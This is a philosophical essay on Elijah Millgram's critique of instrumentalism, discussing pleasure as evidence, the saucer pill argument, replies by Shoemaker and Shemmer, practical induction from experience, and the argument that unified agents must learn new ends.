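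The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that "it's pleasant" is a good final answer to a series of questions about why someone is doing something, which seems to favour the hedonist. A cook might say that she is shopping for lentils to make cucumber soup, and that she is making the soup because it's pleasant. A hedonist takes the last answer to name her real goal. Millgram instead compares it to "that's just how it looks to me", which also ends a series of questions without naming a further goal. Anscombe also noted that one can still ask what the pleasure of it is. That question makes sense if the cook is reporting a judgement that she might explain or take back, but it would be strange if she had just named her ultimate goal.

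### Disagreement, boredom and chocolate cake

One objection to comparing pleasure to observation is that people agree less about what they enjoy than about what they observe. Two people who look in the same refrigerator will usually agree about the milk, but one may love opera and the other hate it. Millgram replies that observers disagree more than this suggests. His example is an actress in a Pedro Almodóvar film whose face looks to him like a Picasso. Some of his friends see the resemblance and others don't, and he is not willing to say that the others are wrong. People also agree about pleasures more than the saying "there's no accounting for taste" implies, because otherwise large industries could not depend on them.

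Millgram adds that different things are desirable for different people. If opera is worth an evening for one person and not for another, their different reactions may both be accurate. This is plausible, but it makes error hard to detect. If the only sign that opera is not worth an evening for someone is her boredom, her boredom could never be a mistake. Sometimes there are other signs, as when MacIntyre's listener, who dislikes Bartók's quartets before she has learned to hear them, finds after a year of lessons that she had been missing what was there. But when two experienced listeners still disagree, Millgram cannot say which is wrong, and he expects such disagreements not to matter much.

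Another objection is that pleasures tend to fade with repetition, whereas looking again usually makes a person surer. Millgram thinks this rests on a confusion. Someone who looks for the milk twenty times keeps confirming the same fact, but the twentieth cup of milk is less desirable than the first, so a person who enjoys it less is judging correctly. Millgram compares this to a bank that charges three dollars for a statement. Each new statement shows a lower balance, and each is accurate. Some pleasures also grow with repetition, as when an exotic cuisine is better at the tenth meal than at the first, which is often the case.

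The reply works for milk, but not for everything. A nurse may have been thrilled the first time a patient she had cared for went home well, and feel very little after twenty years, even though sending patients home well is worth as much as ever. Millgram can say that pleasure is only one kind of evidence and that the nurse has plenty of others. But people still need some way to tell whether a loss of interest reflects a judgement or just fatigue.

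The philosopher Alyssa Bernstein objected with the example of a man who wants a slice of chocolate cake because it will be pleasurable. If pleasure is finding something desirable, then he wants the cake because he wants to find it desirable, which is a strange thing to want and misses the point of eating cake. Millgram replies that the man wants the sensations of eating it, such as the taste and texture, and that these will be pleasurable in the sense that he will find them desirable when he has them. Millgram admits that this reply is somewhat forced. It also makes masochism easy to describe. If pain is a sensation and pleasure is a judgement, someone can feel pain and find it desirable.

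The cake example also shows that people learn little from some pleasures. A man who has eaten chocolate cake a hundred times learns nothing from eating it again, and it would be simpler to say that he wants it because he likes it. Michelle and Pat are better examples for Millgram because both were surprised.

### A pill for wanting saucers

Millgram's account says what could support a desire, but an instrumentalist may reply that desires need no support. Millgram attacked this reply in the second chapter of *Practical Induction* and in an essay called "Deciding to Desire". The essay appeared in 1998 in *Preferences*, a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels, together with an answer by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The argument is a reduction to absurdity:

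1. If instrumentalism is true, a desire gives a person a reason to act simply because she has it.
2. If so, nothing about reasons prevents her from wanting whatever she likes, whenever she likes.
3. But people cannot want things at will.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

People can't make themselves want things just by deciding to, but that might be a limitation of human psychology, like being unable to wiggle one's ears. Millgram therefore imagines a pill that gives a person any desire she chooses. The pill must not work by making the desired thing more enjoyable or by changing her beliefs about it, because that would give her a reason as well as a desire.

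Suppose a woman inherits two thousand saucers. She thinks they are worthless, but it occurs to her that people who own what they want are lucky, so she takes a pill to make her want saucers. The next morning a dealer offers her £300 for the lot. She feels drawn to keep them, but she remembers the pill and knows that the saucers haven't changed since she would have paid someone to take them away. She may well think it would be crazy to turn down the money.

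Millgram thinks that if she sees it this way, the pill has failed. A desire is partly a matter of what a person is prepared to infer from it. Someone who wants a thing takes herself to have a reason to get it, at least if nothing more important stands in the way. If the woman does not think the pull towards the saucers gives her any reason to keep them, it is not a desire in this sense. No improvement to the pill would change that, so the obstacle is one of principle.

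Buckareff reports Millgram's explanation of the obstacle. A desire has consequences for what to do next, but it also commits the person to something that supports it, which Millgram calls a "backward-directed" commitment. For Michelle, that support would be her judgement that tending the tree was worth doing. The woman with the saucers has no such support. Instrumentalists cannot require such support for a person's basic desires, because they hold that justification ends with those desires.

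An instrumentalist might appeal to desires about desires to explain why people don't want things at random. On this view, a student who wants to love physics would keep some desires and discourage others. Millgram replies that wanting to love physics does not make anyone love it. The student can take a course and see whether she comes to love physics, but that depends on more than her wish to.

The saucer case also shows that a reason to have a desire can differ from a reason to act on it. Gilbert Harman's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998) discusses a similar case from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make them painfully ill for a day. They get the money for the intention alone, whether or not they drink. The offer is an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon there seems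 to be no reason to drink the toxin, and anyone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. Likewise, the woman's hope of being content with what she owned gave her a reason to take the pill, but not a reason to think saucers worth keeping.

The argument is weaker on what counts as a desire. An addict who thinks her drug worthless is in much the same position as the woman with the saucers, and most people would say that the addict wants the drug. Holton and Berridge add that an addictive desire typically works more like an intention than like one consideration among others in deliberation, and leads fairly directly to action unless something checks it. Eric Marcus likewise treats desires associated with appetite and desires associated with judgements of the good as two distinct sources of motivation. So perhaps the pill could produce a craving for saucers.

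Millgram can accept this if he narrows his conclusion. A craving might move the woman to hide the saucers from the dealer, and if it made her uncomfortable, she would have a reason to get rid of it. But she would not reason from it as Michelle reasons from her wish to look after trees. The narrower conclusion is that no pill could give her a desire that she regards as a reason while she believes that nothing supports it. An instrumentalist can still ask why she needs anything to support it.

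### Shoemaker's broccoli

*Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer, 2005) reports Shoemaker's reply that if a person could change her taste for broccoli at will, there would be no reason why she couldn't also change her desire to eat it at will. People can't do this because of how they are made, not because it is impossible in principle. Shoemaker therefore rejected Millgram's claim that even an ideal pill would fail.

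The example is well chosen because a woman who took such a pill would have an ordinary reason to order broccoli. It used to taste bitter to her and now tastes good, so she would not feel foolish the next morning.

Shemmer, who defends instrumentalism, thinks that the reply concedes too much. The new desire makes sense only because the taste has changed, so Shoemaker has in effect accepted that desires need reasons. The woman changed the facts, and her desire changed as a result. Besides, someone who wants broccoli for its taste wants it partly as a means to something else she wants. Shemmer thinks the question that matters is whether a person could rationally change, at will, a desire that serves no other desire.

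Shoemaker could answer that liking the taste of broccoli is not a fact about broccoli. If liking a taste is a kind of wanting, as a view like Heathwood's suggests, then someone who changed her tastes at will would change a basic desire at will, and that desire would need no further support. If liking is a judgement that the taste is desirable, as Millgram thinks, then a pill that made her like broccoli would either change what is desirable for her or corrupt her judgement. The broccoli example therefore does not settle the dispute, because what it shows depends on what pleasure is.

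### An instrumentalist who accepts wanting at will

Shemmer accepts that if instrumentalism is true, people could rationally want things at will, but he denies that this is absurd. Most philosophers on both sides have assumed that nobody can directly control their basic desires, though Shemmer mentions Harman as a notable exception.

He objects that Millgram judges what the pill produces before establishing whether it is a real desire. If it is, then according to an instrumentalist the woman has a reason to keep her saucers, though £300 may be a better reason to sell them. If it is something else, she may have no reason to keep them, but then the pill has failed. Even if every such pill failed, people might still be able to produce real desires in some other way.

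Shemmer also mentions people who want expensive gadgets. Someone who can afford a gadget and has no moral objection to buying it may reasonably act on this desire, even if he would think the gadget not worth wanting if he didn't already want it. Many collectors are in this position. When asked why they want one more stamp, they can only say that they collect stamps. Millgram would have to say either that they see more in stamps than they can put into words, or that they have no good reason to go on. The first is often true. A man who has collected for thirty years has usually enjoyed it, while the woman has never enjoyed a saucer. This may be why her desire looks so much worse than his, and if so, the comparison supports Millgram's view.

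Some more careful versions of instrumentalism don't count every desire. Richard Brandt, for instance, counted only desires that would survive full information. Shemmer argues that such a test doesn't provide the support Millgram asks for. He gives the example of a man who wants to go to the beach and would still want to go if he knew that the weather was fine. The man's desire passes the test, but the fine weather doesn't by itself give him a reason to go, since he could know all about it and prefer to stay at home. The desire still has to add something of its own, which Millgram finds unintelligible. Such tests also wouldn't rule out desires acquired at will. The woman already knows everything relevant about her saucers, and she might go on wanting them.

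Shemmer argues that if rational people could want things at will, they would not do it all the time or simply want whatever was easiest to get. Choosing a desire would be an action like any other, so a rational person would do it only when her existing motives gave her a reason to, and most of her desires would stay as they were. The woman could decide to want saucers because she hoped to be content, but she would probably decide against it if she was short of space.

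Being able to want things at will would sometimes be useful. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but whoever gets help first will have no reason to return it. The other knows this, so neither helps and both lose part of the harvest. Shemmer (2004), in *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason*, argues that the dilemma arises only if farmers cannot control what they want. Suppose the farmer whose corn ripens first could give himself a desire to help tomorrow, and his neighbour could tell. The neighbour could then safely help today, so the first farmer has a good reason to acquire the desire. This doesn't show that he can acquire it, and real farmers tend to rely on promises and reputations.

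Derek Parfit and Jonathan Dancy raise a related worry. They argue that if a desire gave a person a reason to satisfy it, it would also have to give her a reason to keep it, which seems wrong. Wanting saucers does not give a woman a reason to go on wanting them. Shemmer (2014), in *Self-governance, reasons and self-determination*, thinks the argument fails but shows that, on the Humean view, the desires a person rationally endorses partly determine who she has reason to be, as well as what she has reason to do.

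Shemmer's position changes what an instrumentalist can say about new goals. Instrumentalists have usually allowed that people can discover new means to their goals, or discover that their real goals were not what they thought. On this view, a change in the real goals themselves merely happened to a person. If people can want things at will, they can also change their real goals for reasons, something critics thought instrumentalism could not explain.

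But a person who adopts an end in this way need not have learned anything about it. The editor of the newspaper's website could decide to care about her readers' messages before answering any of them, because caring would make the job easier to bear. She would be relying on what she already wanted, and would know no more than before about whether the messages were worth her evenings. Michelle's case is different, because she did not decide to love the work before looking for a tree.

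## 1997: Inductive reasoning about ends in unfamiliar situations

Michelle worked on one tree and drew a conclusion about living things in general. *Practical Induction* defends inferences like hers. In a practical induction, a person starts from judgements that particular things were worth doing and concludes that things of that kind are worth doing. In Buckareff's example, a man has drunk many pints of Guinness, each worth drinking, so he concludes that Guinness is worth drinking and can act on this the next time he is at a bar. The conclusion can also be negative, like Pat's about waitressing.

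Millgram thinks that people neglect this, though it may seem too obvious to need a defence. In *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked him for the most underrated tool in practical reasoning, and he answered that people don't pay attention to their own experience. They use it to learn facts but discount it when deciding what to do, because they are supposed to know already what they want.

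### An animator changes her mind

Millgram (2006), in *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think*, sketches the case of someone who photographs people and also animates clay figures. The photography is awkward and makes her miserable. When she works with clay, the time flies and she keeps getting better at it, so she decides to give her time to clay. With some invented details, her reasoning might go like this:

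1. In the spring she photographs a wedding, a violinist and the partners of a law firm. Each job leaves her tense and unhappy with the pictures, and she judges that none was worth doing except for the fee.
2. In the same months she makes three short films with clay figures, about a fox, a quarrelling orchestra and a lighthouse. She judges that each was worth the weeks it took.
3. She concludes that animating clay is worth doing.
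4. In September a bank pays her to animate a clay pig for an advertisement. The agency dictates every movement, and she hates the work.
5. She narrows her conclusion. Animating clay is worth doing when she decides how the figures move.
6. In November a large studio offers her a well-paid job animating other people's storyboards, and a museum offers her half as much to make films of her own. She can live on the museum's money, so she goes to the museum.

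Her conclusion is defeasible. If the museum films bored her, she would have to revise it. If her rent doubled, she might have to take the studio job after all, but she could still think the museum's work was better.

She could also have made the same mistakes people make when they reason inductively about facts. She has very few cases, and only one of them supports the exception. She blames the agency's control for her miserable September, but the cause may have been the deadline. To find out, she could take another commission from a demanding client who is in no hurry.

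Her sample may also be biased. She took the photographs for strangers who were paying her, and made the first three films for herself. Perhaps she dislikes working for strangers and would enjoy photographing her friends. People also tend to give up what disappoints them, which creates another bias. If her first three portrait jobs were unusually bad, she may never take a fourth and find out, whereas she will keep making films and soon discover if the first three were unusually good. Unfairly bad impressions therefore tend to last longer than unfairly good ones, which is a reason to give some disappointing things a second try.

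She may also have put her experiences in the wrong category. The three films were all clay animation, but they were also slow work that she did alone. If she liked the slowness, she might do just as well binding books. Her experience so far fits each of these generalisations, but they would lead her to different jobs.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that ordinary induction has this problem in an extreme form. All the emeralds anyone has observed are green. They are also "grue", an invented word for things that are either observed and green or unobserved and blue. The evidence fits both generalisations, but nobody expects the next emerald to be blue. Harman (1999), in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, points out that a suitable choice of vocabulary can make any hypothesis look simple, so choosing the simpler hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. He suggests considering how easily people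 can use a hypothesis to answer the questions that interest them. By that standard the animator's narrower conclusion is a good one, since before accepting a job she can usually find out who will decide how the figures move.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that facts about a particular subject warrant inductions about it, and that further inductions support those facts. This view, which he summarises on his research page *induction and confirmation*, fits practical induction well. One performance is good evidence about whether a play is worth seeing, because the actors do much the same thing every night. People vary more, so one dinner is weaker evidence about whether a stranger is worth knowing. Newcomers to a field don't yet know which of its features are stable, so their early generalisations are especially unreliable, even though they have little else to go on.

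### Taking someone else's word for it

The animator might have avoided her miserable September by asking a colleague who had worked in advertising. Other people's testimony can provide the starting points of a practical induction, but only if it includes a judgement about whether the thing is worthwhile. Hearing what Mummenschanz did on stage didn't help Millgram, but hearing that the show was vastly entertaining would have. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* points out that someone who relies on such a report is still relying on experience, though it is another person's.

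When a colleague tells the animator that advertising work is wonderful, she has to ask whether he is honest and observant. She also has to ask whether what is worth doing for him is likely to be worth doing for her, because the work may be wonderful only for him. A flatmate's report that there is milk in the refrigerator doesn't raise this second question, since if it is true, it is true for everyone.

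Friends can help with this. Buckareff reports that *Practical Induction* treats testimony as indispensable and discusses it together with the nature of friendship. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, had already examined the role of love or friendship in rationally adjusting one's ends. One reason to connect testimony with friendship is that people know how their friends' earlier advice turned out. If the last six films a friend recommended were worth seeing, the seventh probably is too, and that inference is itself a practical induction. The friend does not need to share the animator's tastes, since someone who reliably loves what she hates is just as useful to her. A close friend may also know her well enough to say that he loved advertising but she would not.

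Friendship can also mislead. A man whose closest friend loves birds may start getting up at five to look at waders. Her enthusiasm is some evidence that birdwatching is worth the trouble, but he may just be enjoying her company. He could find out by going without her a few times.

A stranger's word can be enough when people differ little in the relevant respect. If hundreds of commuters with little else in common say that two hours a day in traffic wears them down, someone considering such a commute should probably believe them. Their agreement is evidence that the commute is bad but, unlike the preference of Mill's judges, does not make it bad. The next commuter could be an exception.

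Some philosophers think that taking other people's word on moral questions is a decent way to be a moral agent, and others think it falls below a minimal standard. Hallvard Lillehammer argues in a 2014 article, listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Practical induction*, that there is no distinctive puzzle about moral testimony. Few people would object to the animator taking a colleague's word about advertising. But people who have done the work themselves usually learn more about it than whether it was worth doing. If she has only his word that it isn't, she may not know what is wrong with it, so she can't tell whether an unusual advertisement would be an exception.

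### The objection that this is only prediction

An instrumentalist can accept that the animator reasoned well and deny that she reasoned her way to a new end. Buckareff sets out the objection with the example of stout:

1. A man has enjoyed the pints of Guinness he has drunk.
2. He predicts that he would enjoy another.
3. He wants a beer of the sort he has enjoyed.
4. So he goes to the pub and orders a Guinness.

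He uses induction about facts to get from step 1 to step 2, and practical reasoning about means to get from steps 2 and 3 to step 4. Since he already had the desire in step 3, he hasn't acquired a new end. If we can divide every practical induction this way, practical induction is not a separate kind of reasoning.

In a 1976 essay called "Practical Reasoning", Harman proposed that people should leave a conclusion to theoretical reasoning if theoretical reasoning alone can reach it. Buckareff calls this the minimality requirement. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) describes differences between the two kinds of reasoning that help explain the requirement's appeal. Wanting something to happen can be a reason to make it happen, but is not a reason to believe that it has happened. And if Mary has two equally good routes to where she is going, she can reasonably pick one at random,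 but Bob, who doesn't know which she took, can't reasonably pick a belief about it at random. If people used practical reasoning to settle questions of fact, they might believe things because they wished them to be true or because they had to pick something. So a man who wonders whether he will enjoy his next pint should look at the evidence.

Harman later softened this position, and Buckareff notes that by 1986 he accepted that revising one's beliefs is sometimes part of practical reasoning. The original position also risks excluding too much from practical reasoning. Working out that the ten o'clock train will reach Leeds by noon is a standard example of finding a means, but it is also reasoning about facts. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* (Sylvan 2020) reports that Kolnai and Williams concluded that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. An instrumentalist can reply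 that the traveller still has to move from knowing about the train to deciding to catch it, and that this step is practical.

Harman also classifies reasoning about what is good or bad as theoretical when it ends in a belief. He could therefore accept the animator's induction as it stands and call it theoretical. This would not help the instrumentalist, because the animator would still have learned from experience that something is worth doing for its own sake. The instrumentalist has to show that the animator learned only how to get something she already wanted.

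Redescriptions like this are a large part of why instrumentalism has lasted. *A phenomenological argument against instrumentalism* (2022) points out that critics of the view usually describe reasoning that either does not seem strictly practical or can be redescribed as a series of steps from means to ends. An instrumentalist could make either reply to practical induction.

### Predictions that match no desire

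Millgram accepts that the redescription is sometimes correct. The man in the pub may well be predicting his own enjoyment and have no new end. But Millgram argues that anyone who wants to redescribe every practical induction must provide, in each case, a purely factual conclusion and a matching desire that the person already had. Together, these must give her a reason to act.

It isn't always easy to find a suitable factual conclusion. Suppose a man volunteers to sit with dying patients. He finds the afternoons sad and tiring and enjoys none of them, but he judges that each was worth it. He can't be relying on a prediction that he will enjoy the next one. He might be predicting that he will comfort the patient, which he wants to do, but he also judges that the afternoons when the patient slept the whole time were worth it. He can predict that he will make the same judgement next time. That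 is a factual prediction, but it is hard to say which of his earlier desires it matches, because he didn't volunteer in order to judge his afternoons favourably.

Millgram relies mainly on the claim that people lack matching desires in new situations. In familiar areas of life, people have desires to match most of their predictions. But new areas of activity keep opening up, and he thinks nobody's desires are general enough to cover them. When someone draws a theoretical conclusion in a new area, Millgram writes, "there will be no matching desire waiting to meet it".

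After a year of running the website, the newspaper editor can make predictions that nobody could have made in 1995. She knows that if she corrects a mistake openly, readers will argue about the correction for days, and some will send her documents. There were no such arguments when she worked in print, so she neither wanted them nor wanted to avoid them. To her surprise, she has found that the last three were worth the evenings she spent on them. If she can reason by practical induction, she can conclude from those three that such arguments are worth having and plan her week around them, whereas if she can reason only about means, she can't tell from her prediction whether to encourage the next one.

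Buckareff is not certain that Millgram has answered the objection. He suggests that a defender of the reduction could still insist, as Harman does, that reaching predictions is not the role of practical reasoning, and he thinks at least some supposed practical inductions end in predictions. He says practical reasoning should end in a practical judgement, an intention or an action.

Buckareff's point is good against some of the examples. "Guinness is worth drinking" can mean "you'll like it". But on his own account practical reasoning can end in a practical judgement, and the editor's conclusion that these arguments are worth having looks like one. She could correctly predict that the next argument will hold her attention all evening and still wonder whether it is worth having. Millgram has already accepted that some cases are predictions. Buckareff's doubt would be more serious if every case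 were a prediction, but he doesn't argue that.

An instrumentalist of Shemmer's kind might say that the editor can supply the missing desire herself by deciding to want the arguments. But on Shemmer's view, a rational person decides to want something only when her existing motives give her a reason to. If her motives favour neither option, she can only choose arbitrarily. That may be reasonable, since Harman allows arbitrary choices between equally good options. But then she could equally decide to want a website without readers' comments, and the three evenings that went well would have no bearing on her choice, though most people would think they should.

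### Looking for a more general desire

A more common reply is that the editor had wanted to do good journalism all along, and that arguments with readers turned out to be part of it. The wish for a blender was reinterpreted in the same way, as a wish for excitement in the kitchen.

*Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* explains why the instrumentalist is unlikely to stop there. If the person who wanted the blender ended up taking evening classes in Portuguese, excitement in the kitchen could not have been the real desire either. The instrumentalist needs a desire that no further change of mind could cast doubt on, and the desire for happiness seems to qualify, because everyone plausibly has it. It would also help with the regress of desires, because if people can't help wanting happiness, their most basic desire is at least not a whim.

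But happiness is what Millgram calls a dummy goal, because people have to work out what it consists of before they can pursue it. An instrumentalist who holds that all practical reasoning is about means must say that working this out is theoretical reasoning. Deciding between a quiet life in the country and a crowded house in the city would then not be practical reasoning, which is hard to believe.

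Replacing happiness with getting what one wants does not help, because people's desires conflict and have to be ranked and organised before people can pursue satisfying them as a single goal. People would have to organise their pleasures too, because skiing, reading poetry and dozing in the sun are pleasant in such different ways. Millgram compares happiness to what Immanuel Kant called a regulative ideal, an assumption that people have to act on without knowing that it is true, rather than concluding that it is a useless idea. Here the assumption is that the things a person really wants can fit together into one life.

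Millgram argues that a desire for health can't be both definite enough to guide people and general enough to apply in any occupation. Suppose two women have each had a mastectomy, and one works in an office while the other is a photographer who has to lift heavy equipment. One procedure may restore the office worker to health, but the photographer will need a different one. "Health" applies to both of them only because it leaves open what they need to be able to do. If we make the goal more definite, it no longer applies to everyone, and experience can turn people against it. Millgram mentions the French Decadents, who thought experience had taught them that health was undesirable.

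The Decadents are not the best example, since they may have given up health for something they already wanted more. Millgram's claim that no desire is both general and definite is also too strong. People in any occupation want to sleep and be free of pain, and these desires would give the editor a reason not to argue with readers until four in the morning. But they wouldn't help her decide whether the arguments matter more than the next day's front page. It is more plausible that no definite desire is general enough to settle most of the choices in a new field.

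The desire to enjoy oneself is a harder case for Millgram. Nearly everyone has it, and one need not be a hedonist to count it as one desire among others. It matches any prediction of enjoyment, however new the activity. If the editor can predict that she will enjoy the next argument with her readers, she has a desire that matches the prediction, so Millgram is wrong to say that she will have none.

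But this desire gives her a reason to treat the arguments as entertainment, and to drop them as soon as she finds something more entertaining. If she has come to care about them for their own sake, that is not a good description of what she learned. Whether enjoyment could teach her anything more depends on whether pleasure is evidence that something is worth doing. The volunteer's reasoning can't be redescribed in terms of a desire for enjoyment, because he does not enjoy his afternoons.

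### A desire to do whatever is worth doing

The instrumentalist's best remaining option is to say that people have a standing desire to do whatever is worthwhile. It is as general as the desire for happiness, and it matches the volunteer's conclusion as well as the editor's. Their reasoning would go like this:

1. Several things of a certain kind turned out to be worth doing.
2. So things of that kind are worth doing.
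3. The person wants to do whatever is worth doing.
4. So she has a reason to do things of that kind.

An instrumentalist can accept steps 3 and 4, but the move from step 1 to step 2 is a practical induction. The instrumentalist has accepted that people can learn from experience what is worth doing, and has added a desire at the end. What the editor and the animator learned explains why one chose arguments with readers and the other chose clay. The added desire can't explain this, because it is the same in everyone and doesn't favour any activity over another.

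The same point applies to belief. Most people want to believe what is true, so we could add this desire to any piece of theoretical reasoning and describe a scientist as choosing her beliefs as a means to having true ones. Nobody thinks this turns all theoretical reasoning into reasoning about means, because the scientist still has to work out what is true.

An instrumentalist could try to withdraw the concession by defining "worthwhile" as "likely to satisfy desires I already have". But the editor's earlier desires did not cover arguments with readers, so this definition would not help her judge them. If "worthwhile" instead means "likely to satisfy desires I will have", she can predict that she will want the arguments next year, but she could make the same prediction about stamps if someone were about to give her Fehige's drug.

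The reply preserves part of Hume's view. A severely depressed man may agree that a walk would be worth taking and still not want to get up. This suggests that judging something worth doing is not enough to make people act. An instrumentalist can accept that people learn what is worth doing and still maintain that they must want something before this knowledge will move them. But that claim is about motivation, and it is compatible with people reasoning their way to new ends.

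If the editor can learn that arguments with readers are worth having, Millgram also needs to explain what would make that conclusion true. MacIntyre (2011), in *Hard Truths, Soft Lies, Solitary Thoughts*, considers Millgram's work as a whole and says that the account of truth it presupposes is one of the areas that badly need more attention. The editor can test her conclusion by having more arguments and seeing whether she still finds them worthwhile, but this only checks some of her practical judgements against others. An instrumentalist who thinks that there are no facts about what is worth doing will not accept their agreement as evidence that the conclusion is true.

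Such an instrumentalist can accept that there is no matching desire. On this view, when the editor's desires don't cover a choice, she has no reason to choose either way and may as well toss a coin. People do draw conclusions from evenings that went well, but that doesn't prove they are entitled to. Millgram answers that people who could not draw such conclusions would be unable to act as single agents in a changing world.

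## 1997 onward: The argument that a single agent must be able to learn new ends

An instrumentalist who recommends tossing a coin assumes that little is lost when a person's desires fail to settle a choice. Millgram thinks that she loses her ability to act as one person. Buckareff considers this the strongest selling point of *Practical Induction*, and the argument he reports goes roughly like this:

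1. Someone who asks "What should I do?" may assume that there is someone who could act on the answer. Otherwise the question would have no point.
2. To act on an answer, she must be unified enough to square her conflicting concerns and act on the result.
3. To do that, she needs connecting judgements, which are judgements about how one concern bears on another.
4. In a world that keeps presenting her with new situations, only practical induction can supply the connecting judgements she needs.
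5. So she can be unified only if practical induction works.
6. So, while she is deliberating, she may treat practical induction as a legitimate form of inference.

The argument's opening assumption and conclusion are modest, but the steps between them are more ambitious. A man wondering whether to call a doctor doesn't first have to prove that he has free will. Millgram claims only that people who are deliberating are entitled to reason this way.

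### A newspaper without a deadline

The newspaper editor has always wanted to be accurate and quick. In print, these concerns rarely gave her trouble because the presses ran at eleven. She checked a story until then and held it for a day if she still had doubts. To connect the two concerns, she relied on the judgement that a day's delay is better than a mistake she can't take back.

The website has no print schedule, so holding a story delays it only for as long as she holds it, and she can correct a mistake in seconds. She cares about accuracy and speed as much as ever, but her old ranking of them no longer helps, because it weighed a day's delay against a permanent mistake and she now faces neither.

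She could give in to whichever concern feels more urgent. *Practical Nihilism* gives an extreme example of where this leads. When drivers' jeeps break down in the Sahara, their thirst becomes so urgent that it overrides everything else, and they drink the battery and radiator fluid, which will poison them without relieving the thirst. They have lost sight of the reason to drink, which is to get water. Less dramatically, the editor might publish a story at noon because a rival is about to, take it down at one because a source is furious, and put it back at two. Each step would serve something she cares about, but she would end the day with neither a quick story nor a reliable one, and she would do no better by tossing a coin each time.

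She also needs connecting judgements because practical inferences are defeasible. Another concern may overturn "The story is probably true and people want to know, so publish it", and she can notice this only if she knows which of her concerns bear on the case and how much.

Experience can teach her this. One morning she reports, on the word of a single lorry driver, that a bridge has closed. Only one lane has closed, and she corrects the report twenty minutes later. In print she would have been ashamed of the mistake for a week, but she finds that publishing was still worth it. She makes similar mistakes about a burst pipe and a cancelled train, and reaches the same judgment. Then she names the wrong man as the person police have arrested. She corrects the story within ten minutes, but judges that being quick was not worth it. She concludes that speed is worth some risk of error when the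 news is about roads and pipes, but not when it could ruin someone's reputation.

An instrumentalist can explain part of this. The editor never wanted to harm innocent people, and she has learned that corrections don't reach everyone who saw the mistake. Her reaction to the bridge report is harder to explain. She already knew how many drivers the report might help and how quickly she could correct it. She didn't know how much it matters to be wrong in public for twenty minutes, because mistakes in print had always lasted longer. As with the blender, the instrumentalist can say she discovered an old desire, but he could have given the same kind of explanation if she had been mortified.

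### Designing an agent for a changing world

So far the argument has taken the perspective of a deliberator who finds that her priorities no longer settle her choices and that she needs new ones. Buckareff explains that Millgram later takes the perspective of someone designing an agent to cope with the situations people face. The designer's problem is supposed to explain why the deliberator, who finds that she depends on practical induction, has no alternative to it.

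Some creatures don't need to learn new ends. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram gives the example of a migrating bird. Winter comes at the same time every year, so the bird needs only a trigger that makes it want to fly south in time. A designer could also rank the bird's desires in advance, because the same ones will conflict every year. The designer can't do this for an agent whose surroundings will change in ways the designer can't foresee.

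The designer could instead give the agent a few fixed ends, such as food, safety and company, and make it very good at finding new means to them. These ends would still conflict, and a ranking that works in one environment can do harm in another. People's strong taste for sugar was useful when sweet things were mostly fruit but is less useful in a supermarket. A better design would have the agent score every experience on a single fixed scale of satisfaction and aim for the highest total. The agent could then settle every conflict and learn from experience how unfamiliar things score.

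The design problem alone does not rule this out. Such an agent might behave much like the editor, and the dispute would then be about the role of the scores. An agent that pursues high scores for their own sake has one end and learns only about means, but an agent that treats them as evidence of how well its activities are going can learn new ends from them, as Michelle did from her pleasure in reviving the tree. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) takes the second view of human beings, counting boredom and disappointment among the signals from which people reason about what to do next. His view depends on his account of pleasure as evidence, which the design problem does not establish.

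### Does needing practical induction make it reliable?

Even if nobody could be a unified agent without practical induction, its conclusions might still be wrong. A walker lost in fog may need her map to be accurate to get home, but her need doesn't make it accurate.

If it is her only map, though, she is sensible to use it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended ordinary induction in a similar way. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but argued that if any method of prediction succeeds in the long run, induction will too, so people have nothing to lose by relying on it. Step 6 is most convincing if we read it as claiming that the editor can reasonably learn from her mornings at the website, even though she may have learned the wrong lesson.

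Millgram's argument seems to support a stronger conclusion. If the editor may assume that she is unified, and unity requires practical induction to work, then she may also assume that it works. But it may work only in the sense that it settles her conflicts. A man who concludes from three bad dinners that company is never worth the trouble has settled many conflicts, and he may be unified but wrong about company. Millgram could answer that mistaken priorities eventually lead to disappointment, which gives people a chance to correct them. That is often true, but this man is unlikely to discover his mistake because he has stopped accepting invitations.

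Millgram has become more sceptical about arguments from what deliberators have to assume. *Practical Nihilism* makes a case that there is no such thing as rationally figuring out what to do. Korsgaard thinks that no one who has to act can take this view, but Millgram now argues that they can. He admits in a note that he drew a conclusion like Korsgaard's too quickly in *Practical Induction*.

Much of his case is about how bad people are at judging what works. For example, surgeons used to inject medical cement into fractured bones to relieve pain. After two careful studies found that this worked no better than a placebo, some spine surgeons still insisted that they had seen it help patient after patient. The surgeons misjudged a means, which doesn't show that people are as bad at judging what is worth doing. But the editor has even less to check her judgement against than the surgeons had,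 because no placebo trial can test what she concludes about her mornings.

### Could plans do the same job?

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention, offers the most serious alternative to the claim that only practical induction can supply connecting judgements. He explains unity through plans and policies. A plan is stable, so a person who has decided which freeway to take to San Francisco doesn't normally reconsider at every exit. A policy is a plan for a kind of situation, and some policies settle how much weight to give different considerations. In Millgram's version of one of Bratman's examples, a university department that is hiring decides to weigh a candidate's field heavily, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank.

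Policies like this connect judgements, but people can adopt them without discovering anything. Bratman thinks that judgements about value often leave choices open, and that people can settle those choices by committing themselves. The editor could decide in an afternoon to publish on the word of one source, correct mistakes within the hour, and never name a suspect. She could then reconcile her concerns and act on the result without having learned anything about their importance.

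Millgram replies that policies don't help with situations nobody has anticipated. He imagines a German-Jewish philosophy professor in the 1930s whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours when making important decisions, and keep politics out of his career. Within a few years he can't hold an academic job and has to wear a gold star. He hears terrible rumours about people the authorities have arrested and "resettled". His supervisor tells him things are bound to get better. If he keeps to his policies he will stay, but he should abandon them and leave the country.

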